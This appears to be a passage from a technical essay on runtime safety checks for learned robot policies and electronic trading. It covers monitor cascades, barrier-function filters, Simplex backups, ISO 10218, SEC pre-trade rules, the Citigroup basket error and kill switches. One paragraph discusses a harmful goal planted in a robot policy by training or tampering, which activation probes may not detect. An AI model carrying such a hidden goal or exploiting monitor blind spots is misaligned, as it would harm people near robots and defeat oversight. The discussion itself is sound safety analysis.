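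Podolinsky and colleagues use this formula to turn their two guarantees into a lower bound on the share of alarms that are real. Their bounds of 58 to 71% were possible only because failures in their simulated tasks were much more common than one run in 20. Methods that guarantee only the false-alarm rate can't give such a bound, because it also depends on how many failures the monitor catches.

Whether 40% is good enough depends on what an alarm does. If each alarm calls a person from another room, that person will soon respond more slowly. If the robot just pauses with its gripper over the table while another monitor runs a more detailed check, 48 unnecessary pauses in 1,000 runs matter little.

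### Calling the large model after an alarm

In a cascade, a monitor that uses little computing power checks every case and passes only the suspicious ones to a monitor that uses more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to 2001 work on object detection, in which a lightweight first stage rejected most candidates and left the computing power for the ambiguous ones. In tests on conversations with language models, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes placed in front of a larger monitor could typically match its performance with a half to a third of the computation.

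AESOP is also a cascade. Podolinsky and colleagues propose a similar one for future work, in which their probe would call a large model in the cloud.

In the last example, the large model would review 80 of every 1,000 runs. If the robot paused for each review, and each took 4.3 s, as Guardian's reasoned verdict does, the reviews would add an average of about a third of a second per run. Pausing for one review in every run would add 4.3 s per run.

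The cascade doesn't make the large model faster, so the robot has to reach a holding state on the proxy's alarm alone, and the alarm has to come early enough for that. If the alarm comes two seconds after the coffee has spilled, the large model's review, however well-informed, is too late to prevent the spill.

A more serious problem, as with AESOP, is that the large model never receives the failures the proxy misses. If the large model recognises 90% of the failures it reviews, it would catch 90% by reviewing every run, but only about 58% (0.64 × 0.9) behind a proxy that catches 64%. Even a perfect large model would catch only 64% behind that proxy. The designer can lower the proxy's threshold, because false alarms now lead only to a pause and a review, but this helps little with failures that the proxy scores as entirely normal.

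In Sentinel, Agia and colleagues ran STAC in parallel with a vision-language model, so that either could stop the robot. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the larger model took 14 s on average to answer. STAC alone caught 44% of failures in which the robot moved smoothly but made no progress. The two together caught 93%, while the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. If STAC had decided when to call the larger model, the larger model would not have been called for the 56% of these failures that STAC missed.

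The parallel arrangement gives up the savings, since the large model runs all the time. A compromise is to call the large model after every alarm and also on a schedule, say every ten seconds, which is soon enough to catch most stalled robots.

Random checks are another option, mainly for estimating how much the proxy misses. In the example, 18 of the 920 runs without an alarm are failures. If the large model reviews a random 5% of those 920 runs, or 46, it should find about one failure. A reasonable estimate of the miss rate would take many thousands of runs.

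### Task failure is not the same as danger

Nearly all of these monitors learn to predict whether the robot will complete its task, but a robot can complete a task dangerously. *SafeStage* (2026) calls this "unsafe success". The term covers both harm during the task and hazards that remain at the end, such as a folded blanket left on a space heater. A progress probe would not flag the blanket, because the robot is making normal progress on its task.

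Robot policies appear to break safety rules often, even when they complete their tasks. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety rules to existing simulated tasks and scored runs of 24 policies. The fifteen policies that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks still broke a rule in 18 to 28% of runs. In a simulated kitchen, policies broke at least one rule in 38 to 56% of successful runs. Some of these violations are minor. One rule forbids moving a neighbouring object by more than 5 mm, which is stricter than most people manage when they take a jar from a crowded shelf. But other rules forbid contact forces above 200 newtons and tilting a held object far enough to risk a spill. The simulations contained no people, so the results don't show how often a robot would hurt someone.

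Training a policy to be more competent can make the mismatch worse. *HazardArena* (2026) pairs safe scenes with dangerous ones that call for nearly the same movements. Policies trained further on only the safe scenes got better at carrying out both versions. A failure monitor would then raise fewer alarms in the dangerous scenes, because the robot fails less often.

The objection applies to what these probes have learned, but a small monitor might still learn to predict danger instead. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one in *SafeLoop*. It uses camera images and the robot's joint readings to estimate the probability of a collision, the probability of an object failure such as a drop, and the time until each. If the risk is high, the robot retreats to an earlier position that the system saved as safe. In tests on 24 simulated tasks and three real ones, this cut hazardous cases by about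 70% without reducing task success or slowing the control loop.

An estimate of the time to a hazard is especially useful for a robot that can also call a large model. If the predicted collision is three seconds away, the robot has time to get a direct verdict from Guardian, but at 300 ms it should retreat first and query the model afterwards. However, SafeLoop covers only collisions and mishandled objects, which are the easiest hazards to label. To predict that a child is about to eat a grandmother's pill, the monitor would need examples of that hazard, as it would for every other hazard it is meant to recognise.

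A large model could supply some of those labels from recordings, as Gemini did for VLA-TuG, but the proxy would then learn the large model's blind spots along with its knowledge. *HazardArena* found that a vision-language model used as a safety layer had blind spots. A probe also has the policy's blind spots, because it reads the policy's activations. If the policy has confused a knife's handle with its blade, the probe has no other view of the scene from which to detect the error.

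Bad intent is even harder to detect, because a competent policy asked to pour bleach into a jug of lemonade will make steady progress with consistent plans. A large model can check that request before the robot moves, when there is plenty of time. But a harmful goal left in the policy by training or tampering may not appear in any request. To train a probe for it, developers would need recordings of a policy pursuing such a goal, and a probe trained on staged examples might not recognise a real one.

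## Backup controllers and safety filters

Besides learned monitors, robots can have safety filters based on the equations of motion. In every cycle of the control loop, the filter calculates whether the robot could still reach a safe state after carrying out the next command. The calculation doesn't depend on how the policy chose the command, so it applies equally whether the policy is careful, broken or controlled by an attacker.

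### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified one. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a parcel robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path along a pavement. A learned controller normally drives the robot. The backup controller steers towards a point slightly ahead on the path, and a decision module chooses between the two in every cycle.

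The module relies on the backup's region of attraction, the set of states from which the backup is certain to stabilise the robot. A robot can still swing into a wall before settling back onto its path, so the designer keeps only the states from which the backup can recover without breaking a safety limit at any point. These states form the recoverable region R.

At each cycle, the module predicts the state x′ that the learned controller's command would produce by the next cycle. If x′ is inside R, the command goes ahead, because the backup could still take over one cycle later. If x′ is outside R, the module must switch to the backup now, because the next cycle would be too late. R covers heading as well as position, so a robot 60 cm from its path may be recoverable if it is pointing back towards the path but not if it is pointing away.

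Switching back is harder than it looks. Two controllers that are each stable can make a robot unstable if they keep taking over from each other, because each may start before the swing left by the other has died away. The usual remedy is a waiting time, called the dwell time T_d. If the backup took over at time t_s, the learned controller gets control back only when

x′ ∈ R and t ≥ t_s + T_d

A fixed waiting time has to be long enough for a slow recovery, so it is too long for most others.

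### A parcel robot with two backups

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, try to make this design less cautious. A guard whose calculated region is smaller than the true one interrupts the learned controller unnecessarily. They use two backups, a slow one that can recover from more states and a faster one that usually recovers sooner. They also calculate separate regions for different bends, so on a gentle curve the robot doesn't have to satisfy conditions meant for a sharp one.

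Most of the computation happens in advance and took about 100 minutes per backup on a laptop. On the robot, the module only has to look up whether the predicted state is in the stored region. A state test also replaces the fixed waiting time. The learned controller gets control back when

xᵀPx ≤ βc

where x contains the robot's sideways and heading errors, P and c come from the advance calculation, and β is a safety factor of at most 1. The left side behaves like energy, falling as the backup brings the robot under control.

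In simulations that used the same equations as the calculation, looking one cycle ahead (0.05 s) was enough to keep the robot within 1 m of its path in all 4,000 runs, even though the stand-in for the learned controller steered the wrong way for three seconds. The real robot needed to look much further ahead. The table combines the results for three circular paths and three choices of backup.

| Look-ahead | Largest deviation | Backup interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit |
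|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.4 m | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 s | 2.3 m | 58 | 36 |
| 0.5 s | 1.1 m | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

The equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. A longer look-ahead compensates for these omissions, but Jäger and colleagues found the right length by trial and error, so the proof doesn't cover it.

Looking further ahead also makes the robot switch earlier. Even in the idealised simulations, where the limit was 1 m, the robot switched at an average of 39 to 41 cm from the path with one backup. With both, the average was 44 cm, a small improvement. On an urban test track, with a neural network driving and a look-ahead of 0.6 s, the backup took over about once per run for roughly a second, and the robot never strayed more than 41 cm from the path.

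Over 81,749 decisions on the robot's 35-watt processor, the module took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst. Both fit easily into the robot's 50 ms period, but the slowest decision took almost 150 times as long as the average one and would have overrun two periods of a 500 Hz loop. Simplicity makes a check fast on average but doesn't by itself guarantee a worst-case time. Jäger and colleagues recommend a formal analysis of the timing, which would be even more necessary on a smaller processor.

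### A cart approaching a wall

A safety filter changes the policy's command by as little as possible and otherwise leaves the policy in charge. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The margin h may shrink no faster than a rate proportional to its current value, so it must not shrink any further once it reaches zero.

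Suppose a cart with a top speed of 1 m/s drives towards a wall, and h is its distance from a line just in front of the wall. If the cart moves at speed v, then h shrinks at v, and the condition becomes

v ≤ αh

With α = 2 per second, the cart may drive at full speed until it is 50 cm from the line. At 10 cm it may do 0.2 m/s. If the policy commands 0.1 m/s there, the filter changes nothing, and if it commands 1 m/s, the filter reduces that to 0.2 m/s. The brakes limit α, because following this rule requires a deceleration of αv, or 2 m/s² at top speed. With brakes half as strong, α could be at most 1 per second and the cart would have to start slowing 1 m from the line.

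A delay means that the measured h is out of date. If the measurement is T seconds old when the command takes effect, the cart may be up to v_max × T closer than it appears, so the filter has to use

v ≤ α(h − v_max × T)

A delay of 20 ms adds 2 cm to the margin. A model that takes 550 ms in the control path would add 55 cm, so under this rule the cart could never get within 55 cm of the line. The filter could let the cart get closer by tracking its recent speeds, but the cart would still have to cover the last stretch slowly.

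A robot arm must obey many limits at once, and the filter has to find the permitted command closest to the one requested. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), which presents a filter for VLAs, describes this method as fast to compute and minimally invasive. Jäger and colleagues (2026) are more critical. The calculation is quick when commands enter the equations of motion linearly, but for other machines its worst-case time is hard to bound. Limits can also conflict, leaving no permitted command. Near a limit, small fluctuations can switch the constraint on and off many times a second, and this chattering makes the movement jerky and wears out the motors.

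### A barrier that isn't a safety filter

The same mathematics can also help with joining action chunks. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution*, present FreeBar, a faster alternative to real-time chunking. Its barrier measures how far the old and new chunks disagree. While the policy refines the new chunk, FreeBar adds just enough correction for the disagreement E to shrink on schedule:

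E(t) ≤ E(0) × (1 − t)^α

Here t runs from 0 at the start of the refinement to 1 at the end. As in real-time chunking, the correction is strongest for the first actions and zero for the last ones.

FreeBar computes the correction with a short formula, whereas real-time chunking works backwards through the policy's network. On an RTX 4090, FreeBar took 86 ms per chunk with π0 and 93 ms with π0.5, compared with 133 and 150 ms for real-time chunking. At the robot's 30 Hz, this reduces the delay from four or five control steps to three. When a robot running π0 sorted moving objects on a conveyor belt, it succeeded in 77 to 90% of attempts with FreeBar and 73 to 83% with real-time chunking, depending on the execution horizon. Its wrist also moved more smoothly with FreeBar. Each success rate comes from only 30 attempts, but FreeBar did at least as well in all eight comparisons on this task.

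FreeBar does not make the robot safe. If the old chunk was moving the robot toward somebody's hand, FreeBar makes the new one start in the same direction, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this forced agreement makes the robot less reactive in fast-changing scenes. They also state that the formula describes an idealised version of the method and does not formally guarantee that the robot stays within a set. A robot that uses FreeBar still needs a safety filter, which has to come last so that nothing changes the command afterwards.

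### Certified safety functions

Factories used fast guards long before robots ran learned policies. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, specifies both what these guards do and how reliable they must be. According to the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition divides robots into two classes. Robots too weak to pose a significant hazard usually need safety controls of performance level b, as defined in a separate standard, ISO 13849, while nearly all others must meet higher requirements. Level b allows less than one dangerous failure of the safety control per 100,000 hours. The stricter level d allows less than one per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation, and no large model has a record close to that.

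The most familiar safety function is the emergency stop. A category 0 stop cuts the motors' power immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the motors brake and then cuts it.

Two other functions let people work near a moving robot. The 2025 edition takes both from ISO/TS 15066, which used to be a separate document. Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person but may not press too hard. Under speed and separation monitoring, it has to slow down or stop before a person can reach it. The required distance is calculated much like the one for a light curtain, but it also includes the robot's own movement. Suppose an arm moves at 1 m/s, its safety system reacts in 0.1 s and it brakes in 0.2 s. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.48 m in that time and the arm covers 0.20 m, so the person and the arm must start at least 0.68 m apart, plus allowances for measurement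 error. Adding 0.55 s for a large model would raise this to about 2.1 m.

The standard was written for workplaces. Its second part, on robot applications and cells, doesn't cover places open to the public (ISO, 2025), so complying with it in a factory doesn't certify a robot for a kitchen.

### Robots that fall over

Cutting the power makes most factory arms safe because their brakes lock the joints, but it makes a standing humanoid fall over. In *Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics says that an early version of its humanoid Digit had a safety controller outside the robot, and a communication fault could make the robot fall. Agility then put a dedicated safety computer on board and added a category 1 stop. This keeps the motors powered until the robot has stopped without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

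A stop of this kind depends on whatever keeps the robot balanced during the stop. If that is a neural network, as in Figure's Helix 02, the backup is unverified and the Simplex argument no longer holds. A designer would need a simpler balance controller with a known recoverable region, and that region may be small when the robot is mid-stride and carrying a heavy box.

Agility announced its newest model, Digit 5, in September 2026. Earlier versions had to work behind barriers, but this one is meant to work near people without them, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). When it detects a person, it can move away, stop or sit down, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*. Sitting is a sensible holding state because a seated robot can't fall far, but sitting down takes time.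 If it took 1.5 s, a person walking towards the robot would cover 2.4 m, so the system has to detect people early. Agility uses NVIDIA's safety platform, Halos, which can help by connecting robots to warehouse cameras that see round blind corners, according to eWeek's *Nvidia’s New ‘Halos’ System Aims to Make Robots Safer Around Humans*.

Humanoids have to hand things to people, so keeping a distance can't be the whole solution. The rules for these robots are still developing. Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that research was slow to take up the key safety standards. China has since published its first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that they recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, a joint-control period of at most 1 ms, and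 at most 20 ms to calculate whole-body movement. A large model could not run inside either loop. At 0.5 m/s, however, the robot moves only 27.5 cm during a 550 ms judgement, so the speed limit also gives a slow monitor more time to act.

### Limits set by a large model

All these guards work with distances, speeds and forces. A filter that keeps a knife 10 cm away from everything would protect a hand, but it would also stop the robot from cutting bread. To allow the cutting, the filter needs outside information about which object is bread and which is a hand.

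*VLSA* (2025) uses a vision-language model to pick out the objects that could obstruct the robot. A detector and depth measurements locate them, and a control barrier function keeps the robot clear. *From Words to Safety* (2025) describes a similar system for mobile robots. A language module turns an ordinary instruction into a settings file, using templates that engineers wrote in advance. A perception module then tracks the relevant objects in three dimensions, and a fast filter enforces the constraints.

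The model can be slow here, as it can when attaching limits to an approval, because a pan on a lit stove stays hot for minutes and the fast layers track its position. The limit is also a number that an engineer can read. Filters that learn from camera images are harder to redirect. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) notes that changing their safety rule typically means redesigning or retraining them, and investigates whether one filter could follow different rules stated in words.

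A new limit can't always take effect at once. Suppose the gripper is 20 cm from the pan when the model enlarges the forbidden zone from 10 to 30 cm. The gripper is suddenly 10 cm inside the zone, and the barrier's guarantee applies only to a robot that starts outside it. The filter can instead enlarge the zone gradually. If its radius grows at a rate g, the permitted approach speed becomes

v ≤ αh − g

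Growing at 0.1 m/s, the zone takes two seconds to reach its new size. With α = 2 per second, the gripper must start to back away once its margin falls below 5 cm. If a cupboard blocks its retreat, no growth rate will keep it outside the zone.

An incorrect limit is the bigger problem. If the model mistakes the hot pan for a cold one and sets no zone around it, the filter will let a plastic bag brush against the pan every time. Nothing in the filter's records would show a problem either. The number of altered commands, a useful warning when a plan doesn't suit the scene, would stay at zero.

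Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that large models should act as assistants whose output other software checks. A generated specification should have the right form, contain no contradictions, trace back to a stated requirement and match the system's observed behavior. They also want uncertain components to report "unknown" instead of passing on a guess as fact. Such checks would catch a negative distance or two zones that leave the arm nowhere to go. They would probably not catch the cold pan, because "no zone needed" is a well-formed answer. An infrared sensor would catch that error, but it could only catch errors involving heat.

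Designers can reduce the damage by letting the model tighten the certified limits but never loosen them. A missed hazard then leaves the robot no less safe than it would be without the model. Tighter limits are not always safer, however, since a lower limit on grip force can make the robot drop a pot of boiling water. The rule also helps only while the certified limits stay strict. A robot that slows down for everything is tedious to work with, and once the model has set sensible limits for a few months, the robot's owners will be tempted to raise the certified limits and rely on the model to lower them when necessary. If they do, a missed hazard would leave the robot less safe than it was before they installed the model.

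## Trading: what is checked before an order goes out

Pre-trade checks screen electronic orders much as a safety filter screens a robot's commands, but they have to work far faster. In the United States, a federal rule specifies what they must cover.

### Races over old prices

Suppose a dealer offers to sell a share for £10.00, and then a jump in stock-index futures makes the share worth £10.02. Fast traders rush to buy at the old price while the dealer rushes to cancel the offer. The exchange processes messages about a given stock one at a time, so the outcome depends on whose message it processes first.

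Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured how close these races are in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*. Ordinary market data can't show this because failed purchases and cancellations that come too late leave no trace in the order book. They obtained all messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts, for 350 large UK companies over 43 trading days in 2015. The data contained about 2.2 billion messages, timestamped by a single clock at the edge of the exchange's network.

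The researchers counted a race when at least two participants went for the same stock at the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed, and the second message arrived too soon to be a reaction to the first. The cutoff was the time the exchange took to answer the first message, typically about 150 microseconds (µs, millionths of a second), plus 29 µs, the fastest reaction in the data.

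The first successful message most often beat the first failed one by 5 to 10 µs. The median gap was 46 µs and the mean was 79 µs. A stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, averaged 537 races a day, or about one a minute, and the average race was worth about £2. The margins may well be smaller now. Guardian takes 0.68 s to give a direct verdict on a robot's subtask, which is almost 15,000 times even the 2015 median gap.

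A trader who waited a few seconds before sending an order would lose every race, but most trading doesn't involve races. In FTSE 100 stocks, races accounted for 22% of trading volume, or 44% under the loosest definition, which allowed up to 3 ms between messages. A pension fund that spends a day selling a large holding could easily wait a few seconds before it starts.

### The Market Access Rule

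Investors generally reach an exchange through a broker. By 2010, some US brokers let customers use the broker's exchange identifier to send orders straight to the market with no checks, a practice called naked access. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, ended it with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which adopted the rule, gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. That is $6 million of orders a second, or $720 million if nobody notices for two minutes.

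The rule requires automatic checks before an order reaches the exchange. They must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, orders whose price or size looks like a mistake, and apparent duplicates. They must also enforce trading halts, the rules on short selling and any ban on a customer trading a particular security.

Brokers can perform other duties after the trade. Their surveillance staff must immediately receive a report of each execution, but need only check for fraud and manipulation "in a timely fashion as warranted by the facts and circumstances". The SEC requires pre-trade checks for regulatory requirements that "can effectively be complied with only before an order is entered". A similar argument supports blocking review in robotics.

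The broker must control the checks itself because it is responsible for everything that trades under its identifier. The SEC says a customer in charge of its own limits would be "policing itself". The broker may buy the software from another company if that company is independent of the customer. It may also assign some regulatory duties to a customer that is a registered broker and knows the final investor better, but the original broker remains responsible for the result.

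### Comparisons and running totals

For an order to trade q shares at price p, the main checks come down to a few lines of arithmetic.

| Check | The order passes if | What the program has to keep track of |
|---|---|---|
| Price band | p is between (1 − b) × r and (1 + b) × r | the current market price r |
| Order size | q ≤ Q and p × q ≤ V | nothing |
| Credit limit | E + p × q ≤ L | the customer's exposure so far, E |
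| Duplicates | n < N | the number of identical orders in the last second or so, n |

The broker sets the other variables in advance. The variable b is the permitted deviation from the market price, and Q, V, L and N are limits on shares, value, exposure and repetition. Checking for trading halts and banned securities requires only a look-up in a list.

The checks catch different mistakes. In one of the SEC's examples, someone means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but types 2 shares at $2,000. No size limit would stop the order, because it is for only 2 shares and is still worth $4,000, but a price check would, because the price is a thousand times too high.

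The credit limit is the hardest check to run because it needs a total across all of a customer's orders. One firm proposed counting only orders that had already traded. The SEC refused because a fast algorithm can build up a large exposure before the first trade reports come back. Brokers must count orders as they enter them. They may discount orders that are unlikely to trade, provided they keep testing the model used to set the discount. The SEC (2011) extended the deadline after industry groups asked for more time to implement the credit limits.

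A broker connected to several exchanges can split a customer's credit limit among them instead of keeping one central total. If the limit is $1 million and there are five exchanges, the broker can allow $200,000 at each. The program at each exchange then never has to wait for data from the other four, but it may refuse an order while the customer has $800,000 of unused credit elsewhere.

Comparisons and running totals fit well in an FPGA, a chip whose circuits an engineer can configure for a particular job. Separate circuits can make all the comparisons at once, so an extra check adds little delay, and the time hardly varies from one order to the next. The limits for one stock take up a few bytes, whereas a large model reads gigabytes of weights for each token. In A-Team Insight's *HPR Launches Maxbot Hardware Gateway*, Anthony Amicangioli, head of the equipment maker HPR, predicts that anything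 between the trader and the market will increasingly move into hardware. He expects software to remain essential after the trade, when speed matters less and the rules change quickly.

### From microseconds to nanoseconds

The published latencies are vendors' own figures, and they vary in what they cover. Nomura (2011) advertised 2.8 microseconds for its connection to the London exchange, including risk checks. A few months later, A-Team Insight's *Delaying The Inevitable* reported that Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley and Nomura claimed their checks added two or three microseconds. Another vendor, Fixnetix, already claimed to run more than 20 checks in under 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). WatersTechnology's *NanoSpeed Launches CME-Certified Ultra-Fast FPGA*, from late 2013 or after, gives a figure of under 60 nanoseconds for a product used on the Chicago exchange CME.

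These figures show no clear trend. A-Team Insight reports that Fixnetix's complete gateway took at least 740 ns, so the checks were a small part of the total. WatersTechnology's *AFTAs 2019* gives 360 ns for an HPR product that runs more than 80 checks. HPR (2026) says its latest complete gateway takes less than a microsecond.

When races are won by 5 to 10 µs, a check that takes 3 µs could change who wins some of them, while one that takes 60 ns will change very few results. A delay that is identical for every trader changes none, because all the messages arrive equally late. A check therefore disadvantages a broker less when a rule requires it of every broker than when that broker adopts it alone.

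This argument gives little support to checking orders with a large model, because the model's delay varies. Aquilina and colleagues found that small random differences inside the exchange's own gateways let the later message win in about 4% of races. If every order had to wait for a model that took anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8 s, that variation would decide practically all races. Dealers would also have to quote worse prices to protect themselves while their cancellations waited.

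Exchanges could remove the races instead. In a frequent batch auction, an exchange collects orders for a short interval and trades them together, so arriving 10 µs earlier brings no advantage. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating these races would cut investors' cost of liquidity, roughly what they pay to trade immediately, by 17%. Batching would also leave more time for checks, but no more than the interval allowed.

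### Orders that pass every check

A pre-trade check tests an order's numbers, which don't show the trader's purpose or whether the strategy makes sense. Suppose a broker limits each order to 1,000 shares and $50,000, requires prices within 5% of the market, and caps exposure at $10 million and identical orders at 20 a second. The best offer to buy a share is $20.00, and the best offer to sell is $20.02.

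A trader offers 800 shares at $20.02, then enters six orders to buy 900 shares each, at prices from $19.99 down to $19.94. The buy orders make it look as if demand is strong and the price is about to rise, so somebody buys the 800 shares at $20.02, and the trader cancels all six buy orders. This is spoofing, but every order passes every check because the largest is worth about $18,000, all seven together come to about $124,000, and no two are alike.

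A faster reviewer would not have solved this, because even a large model that answered in a nanosecond would have had no good reason to refuse the first order. Each buy order would have been legitimate if the trader had been willing to let it be filled, and there was no evidence otherwise until the trader cancelled. Even one set of cancellations is weak evidence, because honest traders often change their minds.

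A strategy can also do harm without bad intent. Suppose that, under the same limits, a program with a bug buys 500 shares at $20.02 and immediately sells them at $20.00, ten times a second. It loses $10 on each round trip, or $360,000 an hour. The checks don't stop it, because no order is worth more than $10,010, the position keeps returning to zero, and ten identical orders a second are within the limit.

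A $50,000 cap on the day's losses would catch this bug and stop the program after 500 seconds. The check is just another running total, but somebody has to think of this kind of harm before they can add it. A large model could spend hours looking for such flaws in the program before the market opens.

Some firms judge difficult cases poorly even when they leave them until after the trade. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, found firms whose surveillance could not detect a range of manipulative schemes, according to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Besides spoofing, these included wash trades, in which someone trades with themselves to fake activity, and marking the close, or trading late in the day to shift the closing price.

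### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million worth of European shares as a hedge. The order form had separate fields for the dollar value and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth thousands of dollars, so this created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what followed.

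A missing data feed made the mistake harder to notice. The trader checked the total in a field that multiplied the quantity by the index price. Without a price, the software used −1, so the field displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by limits on individual stocks | 58 | $248bn |
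| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7bn |
| Sent to an algorithm for sale over the day | 284 | $189bn |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163bn |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

Citigroup had hard blocks, which a trader could not override, at $2 billion or 200 million shares per stock. This desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although the New York desk had one at $4 billion. The FCA concluded that such a block would have stopped the entire order, so the safeguard Citigroup most needed was a single comparison of the basket's value with a limit. A $4 billion limit would still have let through a basket almost 70 times the intended size, because it has to leave room for the largest legitimate trades.

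Limits also go out of date. Citigroup's trading system suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved by 15%. Staff had raised this threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. At 5%, the system would have suspended more of the orders.

The algorithm cut the remaining orders into small pieces, which hid their full size from the exchanges. Prices fell sharply as it sold, and one broad European index dropped by just over 4% within five minutes. The trader cancelled the basket about 14 minutes after the selling began, and Citigroup lost $48 million. One monitoring team failed to act on 284 alerts, and another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, according to the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

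Holding back an unsent order is usually safe, but it can be costly when the order is half of a pair. The PRA describes a 2018 case in which a limit contributed to a loss in this way. Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price, and the exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase. They split it and bought 2 million shares before the closing auction ended, without making the matching sale. This pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

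### A person as the gate

A person had to clear the 2022 basket twice. The first pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The full list filled 40 screens and would have taken almost 12 minutes to read at one second per warning. The trader could override all the soft warnings with one click, without scrolling down. The most useful warning, about the value of the whole basket, gave no figure because of the missing data.

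The second pop-up did show a total, about $196 billion for the 291 remaining orders, and the trader clicked "OK". The first pop-up appeared at 08:56 and the algorithm started at 08:56:40, so both approvals took less than a minute.

There was time for a five-minute review of this order, since the algorithm was going to sell the shares over the rest of the day. But the person approving the order was also the person who had made the mistake, and had just seen a number that seemed to confirm it. People who see long lists of harmless warnings probably also learn to dismiss them, so they may give a clear figure in one warning no more attention than the rest.

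The same trader recognised the problem at 09:07 on a different screen, which showed a position of minus $800 million and falling when it should have shown plus $1.075 billion. The trader had opened that screen to check the position, and it did not require any approval.

One disaster shows that a person with enough time and the authority to refuse an order can still approve one that is 3,000 times too large. We can't tell from it how often human approval works, because errors that traders catch at a pop-up never lead to a regulator's notice.

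A large model could have read all 711 warnings in seconds and compared the basket with the client's request. That comparison would also help with errors too small to reach a $4 billion limit. Guardian's slower type of verdict takes 4.3 s, which would be fast enough for an order that takes all day. The model would need the power to hold the basket until somebody resolved the discrepancy, because otherwise it would only have added one more warning.

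## Trading: alerts, kill switches and halts

Pre-trade checks test a trading algorithm's orders one at a time. Someone also has to notice when the whole stream of orders has gone wrong and stop it. The mechanisms for doing this act anywhere from under a second later to the next day.

| Time after the first sign of trouble | What happens | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Under a second | an exchange pauses trading in one contract for 5 to 10 s | a program at the exchange |
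| Up to 5 s | an alert reaches the firm's staff | a program at the firm |
| Whenever somebody acts on the alert | a kill switch cancels the firm's open orders | usually a person at the firm |
| Minutes | all exchanges halt a stock or the whole market | a rule about prices |
| The next trading day | surveillance software reports suspected manipulation | a program, then investigators |

### The five-second alert

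*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets the EU's rules for firms that trade by algorithm. Article 16 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk-control team that doesn't answer to that trader to monitor it in real time whenever it is sending orders. The firm's software must produce an alert within five seconds of an event that calls for one, such as the algorithm setting off an exchange's circuit breaker.

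The regulation sets no such time limit for the response. The firm must act "as soon as possible" and, if necessary, withdraw from the market in an orderly way. In the latency budget, the five seconds cover sensing and a first automatic judgement, but the human judgement and the reaction have no fixed limit. Alerts alone achieve little. In 2022, one of Citigroup's monitoring teams failed to act on 284 of them.

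To address slow responses under load, Article 10 requires a firm to test its alerts, kill switch and other controls once a year at twice the highest message volume of the past six months. A monitor is most likely to fall behind when an algorithm is sending a large number of orders, which is also when staff most need it.

### What a kill switch cancels

Article 12 requires every such firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. With that information, it can stop one faulty algorithm and leave the others running.

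But a faulty program can send new orders as fast as the firm cancels the old ones, so the firm has to shut down the program as well. Article 14 separately requires arrangements for shutting down an algorithm, a policy on using the kill switch, and another way to manage the remaining orders and positions. The shutdown must not cause disorderly trading.

Neither step undoes a trade. If a dealer has bought $10 million of shares and was about to sell futures as a hedge, the kill switch leaves it with unhedged shares. Sending no orders is therefore only partly a holding state for a trading firm, because the value of what it owns keeps changing with the market.

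The kill-switch rule has applied since 3 January 2018, and Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*, an entry in a legal database, lists no known changes to it. The UK kept the regulation after leaving the EU. In the resilience chapter of the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), only Article 9, on firms' annual self-assessment, has changed, with a new version since October 2025.

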